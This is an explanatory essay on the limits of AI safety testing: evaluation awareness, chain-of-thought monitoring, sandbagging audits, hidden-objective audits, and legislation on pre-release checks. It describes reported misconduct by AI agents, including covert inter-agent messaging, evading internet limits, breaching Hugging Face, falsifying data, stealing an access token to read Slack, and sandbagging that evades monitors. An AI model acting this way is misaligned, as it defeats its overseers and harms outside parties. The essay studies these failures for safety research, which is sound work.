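If a model passes n tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. With invented but realistic numbers, 10,000 clean tests put the rate below 0.03 per cent. If customers then use the model 100 million times, the tests can't rule out 30,000 failures, though there may be none. To reduce the bound to a single expected failure, the testers would need 300 million clean tests.

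Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data, with a prompt explaining the harm that inaccurate data would cause. According to OpenAI's summary in the system card, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. By the formula, its true rate of falsification under those conditions could still be as high as about one in 6,700.

A bound like this is good enough for most products, because their failures are small and the company can correct them, but not when a single failure could do severe harm that can't be undone. The formula also treats each use as independent. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a situation that makes one copy fail may make thousands fail together.

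### What happens when a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It can make a test uninformative even when the statistics are correct. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and temporarily reduced pollution. Like the evolving programs in Korzekwa's example, the software reacted to signs of a test without any intention to deceive.

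Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. Let m be the probability, before the test, that a model is misaligned. Let a be the chance that an aligned model passes and r the chance that a misaligned one does. After a pass:

P(misaligned) = (m × r) / (m × r + (1 − m) × a)

In this example, with invented inputs, a model has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned (m = 0.2), and 99 per cent of aligned models pass the test (a = 0.99). If misaligned models pass only 30 per cent of the time (r = 0.3), a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to 0.06 / 0.852, or 7 per cent. If misaligned models usually recognise the test and pass 95 per cent of the time (r = 0.95), a pass lowers it only to 0.19 / 0.982, or 19 per cent.

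| Chance that a misaligned model passes | Misaligned, after one pass | Misaligned, after three passes | Misaligned, after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 0.7% | 95% |
| 95% | 19% | 18% | 56% |

The third column assumes that the three tests are independent. Repeated passes on a good test soon settle whether the system is safe, but if the system can recognise the test, further passes add almost no evidence. A failure is informative in both cases, so a test can be worth running even when a pass is worthless as evidence.

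Kovařík and colleagues also ask what a misaligned model would do if it chose its behaviour strategically. In their example, a company has built a coding assistant and initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is misaligned and wants to plant security holes in customers' software. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant for 10,000 uses only if it finds no planted holes.

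If a misaligned assistant planted holes 1 per cent of the time, whether or not it was being tested, it would almost certainly fail, so a clean record would cut the probability that the assistant was misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that recognised every test would plant holes only after release, so a clean record would leave the probability at 50 per cent.

An assistant that can't tell tests from real use risks discovery every time it plants a hole, so its best strategy is to plant one about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing all the tests, after which it plants about ten holes in 10,000 uses. The tests catch it more often than not, and if they don't, the risk of discovery still limits the damage. But by Bayes' theorem, a clean record would still leave about a 27 per cent chance that the assistant was misaligned.

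Real tests probably fall between these cases. If real use sometimes contains signs that no test can imitate, a misaligned model could behave well until it saw one, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't raise the chance of catching it. A developer with a limited budget may therefore learn more by making its tests more realistic than by running more of them.

### How often models recognise tests

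In one experimental OpenAI training run, measured evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Researchers usually measure it by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, and counting how often it mentions that it may be in a test. The true rate could be higher, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

Apollo found that a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6 per cent. It also misbehaved far less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the research task without the warning about harm, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But because of Astra's awareness of being evaluated and the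 short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned.

OpenAI tried to make a test that Astra would find harder to recognise. It took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, kept the conversations unchanged, and had Astra produce the next turn with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, against 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 34 of Astra's turns as seriously misaligned, and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so stated awareness, at least, doesn't explain the improvement.

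OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol guess which of two records was the real one. It chose the simulated record 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. By this measure the simulation was quite realistic. But GPT-5.6 Sol was the older and weaker model, and a more capable one might notice differences that it missed.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes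 correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the environment was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. The institute doesn't know whether that was the case. It notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then exceeded their instructions.

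The problem extends beyond OpenAI's models. Over 100 experts helped prepare the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which came out in February, seven months before Astra. It concluded that reliable safety testing before release had become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

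### Reading a model's reasoning

Until recently, developers could partly address evaluation awareness with *chain-of-thought monitoring*. If a model had to reason in writing before doing anything complicated, a second model could check that reasoning for plans to deceive. Astra has made this method less effective.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. Astra's written reasoning is shorter and less often contains evidence of misbehaviour. Astra can also do more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate. Astra also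 has more control over its written reasoning. When the institute told the models to follow a rule about the form of their reasoning, Astra complied in 93 per cent of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 per cent.

These abilities matter most for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide its abilities. OpenAI instructed both models to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning detected nearly all of the deliberate errors, but a monitor reading Astra's detected fewer than 11 per cent. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra. Seeing the model's actions doesn't help much either, because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. Sandbagging is therefore a third possible explanation for a failed capability test, besides a lack of ability and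 poor elicitation.

OpenAI was testing what Astra could do when told to, and found no sign that it sandbags unprompted. When OpenAI asked Astra to solve difficult mathematics problems secretly while doing another job, a monitor with access to everything Astra wrote and did caught it every time. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so a plan that requires long thought would probably still be visible.

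But the loss of visibility makes it harder to verify OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned. The monitor, which flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, reads the models' reasoning. If Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating evidence, it would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. This can't be the whole explanation, because Astra also improved on tests that grade actions. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and left open a forbidden shortcut through the surrounding computer systems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result is weak evidence about other situations, since the test covered only two planted services.

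OpenAI takes the decline in monitoring seriously and says developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning. If the decline continues in later models, the company expects to lose much of its confidence that its present monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

### What tests still catch

Testing is still useful, because for many dangers a lower bound on a system's abilities is enough. OpenAI's evaluations showed that Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That was enough to call for stronger safeguards, whether or not Astra could do more. Inconclusive results can also justify safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added them to new models in 2025 after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

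Tests also catch carelessness, which a model has no reason to hide. OpenAI placed models in simulated offices where they met a barrier such as an access restriction. Astra looked for a way around it in 19 per cent of runs, down from 64 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on staff conversations, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted an access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Such faults probably account for most of the harm that today's models do through misalignment, and developers can find and correct them with ordinary tests.

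Barnett and Thiergart would accept nearly all of this, and they recommend more testing. The disagreement is about whether anyone should be reassured when tests find no problems. Such a result is somewhat reassuring when the feared failure is common, or when the testers are more skilled than the people who might misuse the model, but much less so when the fear is that a capable model is concealing its aims.

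Kovařík and colleagues think the evidence is far from conclusive for the more pessimistic view that tests will fail completely on superintelligence, so that improving them only creates a false sense of safety. More capable AI will be better at recognising tests, but it will also help developers build more realistic ones, and nobody knows which ability will grow faster.

### Looking inside the model

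A model may be able to control what it writes but not the internal calculations that produce it. Testers who can read these calculations might therefore detect a hidden goal that never shows in the model's behaviour. Audits of models with planted faults are the best evidence so far on whether this works.

In the Anthropic study *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers planted a goal in a model, which was to exploit known errors in the scoring system used in its training, and trained the model not to reveal it. Four teams looked for the goal, and three found it. All four could use behavioural tests and tools for examining the model's internal workings, but only three could analyse its training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the teams' success depended heavily on access to samples of that data, and the team without it failed.

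That dependence limits how far the result applies to a new frontier model. When researchers plant a goal, the training data contains the material they used to plant it, but if a model develops a goal of its own, the data may contain nothing so obvious.

The auditors did much worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It gave the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A second team had a combined 160 hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. The probes worked better than reading transcripts and correctly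 flagged one sandbagger, but the planted habits also triggered them.

In a second phase, the auditors could train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. A developer could therefore remove sandbagging without first detecting it. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to correct than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. They also warn that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate success rates.

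The method also requires a correct answer, which the auditors took from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones they were examining. Barnett and Thiergart had objected a year earlier that testers can train a model to reveal an ability if they have examples of the task done well, but that they have no such examples for abilities beyond any human or existing AI.

For *AuditBench*, the largest study of this kind, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism towards AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods of training the models not to confess. They used an AI agent instead of human auditors, which allowed them to repeat each investigation 16 times with different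 tools.

When the agent could only chat to a model, it found the hidden behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, and didn't look inside the target. The scoring was generous, since the agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

Tools that examined the models' internal workings helped with some targets. In one group of models, the agent found the opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, which pointed it towards government and regulation. But other tools did even better on the same models. On the models with stronger training against confession, the internal tools made the agent slightly worse on average. Against the hardest group, which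 had learned its behaviour from example conversations, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Often a tool produced the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. In one case, the hidden behaviour was writing code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The internal tool showed concepts connected with programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never guessed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues expect this gap to narrow as agents improve. They add that planted behaviours may be easier to find because this kind of training changes only a small and readable part of a model.

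These results are discouraging partly because the auditors had an advantage. The targets in both studies were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model far less capable than the leading ones, while Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing agent ran on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither study tested whether auditors could find a hidden goal in a system more capable than themselves, as they would need to with smarter-than-human AI. Kovařík and colleagues add that an advanced system might know its internal workings are being examined and might make them less informative, though this is probably harder than fooling an ordinary benchmark.

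### What would restore confidence in tests

Suppose an independent body plants a hidden goal in half of 120 models and gives all of them to auditors. The auditors find all 60 goals and flag none of the other models. By the 3/n rule, they miss at most about 5 per cent of hidden goals and wrongly flag at most about 5 per cent of models without one. In the example with a 20 per cent chance of misalignment, a model that passed such an audit would have at most about a 1.3 per cent chance of being misaligned, compared with 19 per cent after the recognisable test.

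A test in which auditors look for goals planted in a model would be evidence about smarter-than-human AI only if the model were clearly more capable than the auditors and any AI systems they used. The people planting the goals would also have to know the auditors' methods and try to defeat them. The result would have to hold for different kinds of training, since the best tool in AuditBench worked well on one kind of model and hardly at all on another.

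The auditors would also need to find faults that nobody planted. Developers could provide early versions of models from their archives that turned out to lie or tamper with tests, and some of those faults have never been published. If auditors could find these faults without being told what to look for, that would answer much of the objection that planted goals are too easy to find.

A developer could also check its alignment evaluations against real use. Before each release, it would publish the rate of serious misbehaviour it predicts from its tests. An outside body would then compare this prediction with the rate in a random sample of real use. It would examine what the model did as well as what it wrote. Accurate predictions for one model would be modest evidence that the tests are reliable. If the predictions stayed accurate for several generations while the gap in capability between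 the models and their auditors grew, that would be good reason to trust a clean result on the next model.

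## Do checks at release come too late?

Korzekwa warned in 2023 that an AI system can do harm before its release. Before release, a company trains, stores and tests the model, and often uses it for its own research. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that it was therefore a mistake to treat undeployed models as safe. Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 supported part of that argument, and OpenAI and some lawmakers have since proposed earlier checks.

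### METR's argument

METR described three ways a powerful model can endanger the public before its developer releases it. First, somebody could steal the model's weights. A company can end the risk from malicious customers by withdrawing a model, and the risk from internal use by no longer using it, but thieves can take the weights for as long as the company keeps them. Second, employees could secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. Third, a misaligned model could act on its own during training or internal use, for example by sabotaging AI research, copying its weights off the company's computers, or persuading or coercing people to support it.

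Researchers who study dangerous pathogens have to take strict precautions long before anyone uses their work. METR wanted similar rules for AI that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. It added that a company developing a model in secret exposes the public to these risks without their knowledge or consent.

METR wanted companies to keep testing models before release, but not to rely on those tests alone. It called them "likely a necessary measure", because they can prevent many harms by outsiders, such as cybercrime or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

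### What happened before release in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July is the clearest example of a model doing harm before release. The model mainly responsible was a research model that its developer never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A law that required checks only at release would not have applied to it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
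|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices such messages and unauthorised internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents cause an outage |
| 8 July | With security tests running again, agents regain contact with one another and the internet |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
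| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the intrusion to its own agents |

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in contact joined the attack, according to METR's August report.

The agents did this harm while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, partly to decide which safeguards they would need in deployment. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. A law that requires developers to test for hacking ability before release makes them run tests of this kind. These tests can themselves be dangerous, so developers need protections in place before testing starts.

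The attack is weaker evidence about released models. OpenAI claims in a heading of its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR didn't check that report in its investigation. If the claim is right, OpenAI had suitable safeguards but was reserving them for a later stage.

The agents were also far from being smarter than people in general. They spent days trying to satisfy a check that they wrongly believed was part of the scoring system, so their attack gained them nothing. Faults in the test also contributed to the breach. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93 per cent came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were impossible. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

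Anthropic's incidents depended even more on human error. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, after what it called a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet (Tech Policy Press). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and the breaches dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The breaches show that a test can harm real companies months before the public hears of it. They are weaker evidence of misalignment, because a model told to attack targets in an exercise can do real damage without disobeying anyone if the exercise is connected to the internet.

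The third incident happened in training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that on 20 September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI stopped the training run. This was much less serious than breaking into another company, but it happened almost four weeks after OpenAI announced that it was restricting internet access in response to the July attack. OpenAI knew about the danger and was working on it, but still had a failure of the same general kind.

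All three incidents involved the last of METR's dangers, a model's own conduct, so they aren't evidence of how likely theft or misuse by employees is. None involved AI smarter than humans. The configuration errors make it harder to tell how badly the models were aligned, but they don't weaken the point about timing, because companies will make such errors with more capable models too.

### Which laws cover training and internal use

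The laws and bills differ in when their duties begin.

| Text | During training or internal use | At release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer's plan must cover catastrophic risk from internal use | Report on the model |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assessment of serious risks throughout the model's life | Full safety report |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Plan must cover internal use; assessors review it; the Secretary of Commerce can suspend it | Report on the model |
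| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's rewrite | Would add disclosure and audits for AI that helps to build AI | Bill text not yet published |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Doesn't cover systems the company keeps to itself | Ability to shut the system down; incident reports |
| American AI Security Act | Duties begin at release | Government review |

SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published plans how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. They must also regularly send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law lets each company choose its method. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with SB 53 and the European rules, applies its risk assessments to released models. It applies them to internal models only "in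 some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight. That looks narrower than SB 53, which covers internal use in general and names circumvention as one example.

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Companies that follow it assess the most serious risks during development as well as later, but the full report on a model isn't due until they put it on the European market. It is less clear how far the code would cover a research model that its developer never intends to sell, like the one behind the July attack.

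As introduced, the FRONTIER Act covers more of what happens inside a company. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says a large developer's plan must cover the security of its weights and its decisions about internal use, which addresses theft as well as misalignment. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend development, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. That power wouldn't have prevented the July attack, because the attack caused far less damage than the bill's definition requires and nobody outside OpenAI knew about the agents' earlier behaviour. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, asked Congress to let the government push companies to close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

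Companies use AI to build AI long before they release the result, and Trahan's rewrite deals most directly with this internal use. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released bill text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Auditors would also need ways to measure the risks. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in a proposed federal framework relied on methods that "do not yet exist", including measures of recursive self-improvement and loss of control. A company can disclose how much of its research is done by AI, as Anthropic has, but auditors have no agreed way to tell when that amount becomes dangerous.

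The AI Kill Switch Act, Congress's most direct response to the July attack, wouldn't have covered it. The Act applies to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents in "structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack began in such a test, with an unreleased model. The exclusion exists because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to report every instance might test less. With a narrower exclusion, the Act could require a report whenever a test affected somebody else's computers.

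The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The review would help guard against misuse by customers, but it would not address what a model does during training.

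### Can developers simply check earlier?

A supporter of the frontier bills can reply that the check comes at the wrong moment and that lawmakers could move it earlier. METR itself recommended that companies, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to forecast a model's capabilities and avoid developing one that their safeguards can't handle.

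Companies had already accepted much of this in principle. In its first safety framework, OpenAI promised to run tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.) If a new model used ten times as much effective compute as the last one, the company would test it at least three times during training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' policies typically called for tests during training as well as before and after deployment.

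Such a schedule is useful only if the results reach somebody who can act on them. In May, one team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Better internal reporting might have prevented the attack without any advance in testing.

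On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter arrangement, in which a developer would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case covering the technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and how the company investigates misalignment. Two years earlier, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had suggested that developers use safety cases to explain why a system was safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

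A developer has less to prove in a safety case for training than in one for release. The model runs only on computers that the developer controls, so the case doesn't have to cover how the model would treat millions of customers. OpenAI still calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unanticipated complexity.

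By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An earlier case suggests that moving in stages helps. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. Existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures, and they were found before public release only because employees were already using the model. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned, and then restored limited access.

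On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that every leading developer prove that its safeguards are sufficient before crossing agreed capability thresholds. They suggested defining the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). A developer can measure perplexity during training, long before it can test the finished model. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also did not specify who would enforce the thresholds, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

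### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in finding it convincing. In September, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, where they could see a model during training. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea, but later that month there were still no agreed basic standards for such evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

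METR's investigation of the July attack shows what this access can achieve. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. When they pointed out gaps in their data after the earlier visits, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which no outsider could have obtained otherwise.

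OpenAI decided the scope, however, and excluded the training incidents that preceded the attack. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced decisions about drafting and redaction. An evaluator who works at a company permanently could notice problems sooner, but would depend even more on the company's goodwill. A law could reduce this dependence by giving evaluators a right of access that the company couldn't withdraw.

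METR has since called for independent investigations with deeper access, which could take weeks or months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably work.

Access also doesn't mean evaluators can understand what they see. METR had so many transcripts from July that it had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents it called "often-unreliable". Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, said that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026)).

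### Does an earlier check answer the main argument?

A simple calculation separates the effect of testing earlier from the effect of testing better. Suppose a developer tests a model every T weeks during training, and each test has a probability d of detecting a dangerous tendency. If the tendency appears at a random moment between two tests, the next test is on average T/2 weeks away. The tests that miss it add an average of (1 − d)/d further intervals. The expected delay before anyone detects the tendency is therefore:

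T/2 + T × (1 − d)/d = T × (1/d − 1/2)

With invented numbers:

| Chance that a test detects the tendency (d) | Tests every 4 weeks | Tests every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| 50% | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 5% | 78 weeks | 39 weeks |

Good tests find the problem within weeks, so running them during training can prevent harm that a check at release would miss. With poor tests, finding it takes nine months on average even if they are run every two weeks, and the model may have finished training long before then. The real delay could be much longer, because the formula assumes the tests are independent, and a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next.

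The agents in the July attack were easy to detect by this standard. They wrote openly about what they were doing, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of it within about two weeks of the first message. Earlier checks would probably have worked on them if the company had acted on the results. The argument against the frontier bills concerns systems that are much harder to catch, and nobody yet knows whether a check would work on those, even if it were done earlier.

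A developer might try to avoid that question during training by arguing that the model couldn't do serious harm even if it were misaligned. OpenAI relies heavily on containing and monitoring its models at this stage because, it says, it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. To make this argument about smarter-than-human AI, a developer would have to establish an upper limit on what the system can do. Barnett and Thiergart object to inferring such limits from tests, and their objection applies during training as much as at release. Following METR's advice not to train models beyond what safeguards can handle also requires forecasting an upper limit.

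Earlier checks still have two advantages. No customers depend on a model that is still in training, so stopping the run costs a company less than a recall. Each check also covers a smaller increase in capability than a single check at the end would, which helps if good behaviour carries over from one level of capability to the next. But smaller increases don't overcome Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that no test run before an AI can resist correction will reproduce the conditions after it can.

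The timing of checks would matter most if a system became able to resist correction during training. Even a perfect test at release would then come too late. Only a check during training could help, and developers would still need one that works. OpenAI's leaders have also argued, in their November proposal as reported by InfoCom, that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They want developers to limit how far AI surpasses people, and to raise the limit only as confidence in safety methods grows.

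## Could AI systems do the alignment research in time?

Until recently, people did nearly all alignment research. If AI systems take over much of the work, its past pace is a poor guide to its future pace, and premise 2 loses much of its support. The AI that helps companies build more capable models could also find ways to align them, as OpenAI argued in September 2026. Automation might even help alignment research more than capabilities research, because few people have the experience to work on alignment and many alignment experiments need little computing power.

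### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

OpenAI adopted this approach in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that current alignment techniques wouldn't work on superintelligence because people couldn't reliably supervise it. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast computing power to expand its work. They planned to test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected them.

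They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems, and OpenAI promised them 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured. They would count the problems as solved only if their evidence convinced other experts in machine learning and safety.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six unnamed sources who said the team never received anything close to that share and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. One source said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20 per cent. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. The team broke up before it could test its main idea, so its failure is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about whether AI can do alignment research.

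Leike continued the work at Anthropic, as did Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom Fortune (2024) listed among researchers who had left OpenAI. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The original four-year deadline falls in July 2027, eight months before OpenAI's current target date for an automated AI researcher.

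### Anthropic's test on ten known failures

The best evidence that AI can do part of this work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could train ten known faults out of other models. Those models were openly available and had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models.

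| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that an attacker has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that it has the information to know is false |
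| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how it performed. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. The rules forbade agents from training on test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

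Chen and colleagues used three to five public tests for each failure. For each test, they calculated how far a method moved the model towards a perfect score:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model gives honest answers 40 per cent of the time before training and 85 per cent afterwards, the method has closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75 per cent of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of n tests by multiplying these shares and taking the nth root, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one test on which it made no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

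The agents found methods that reduced each of the ten failures. For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on an extra test the agents didn't know about. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better than no treatment in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated auditing tool.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary.

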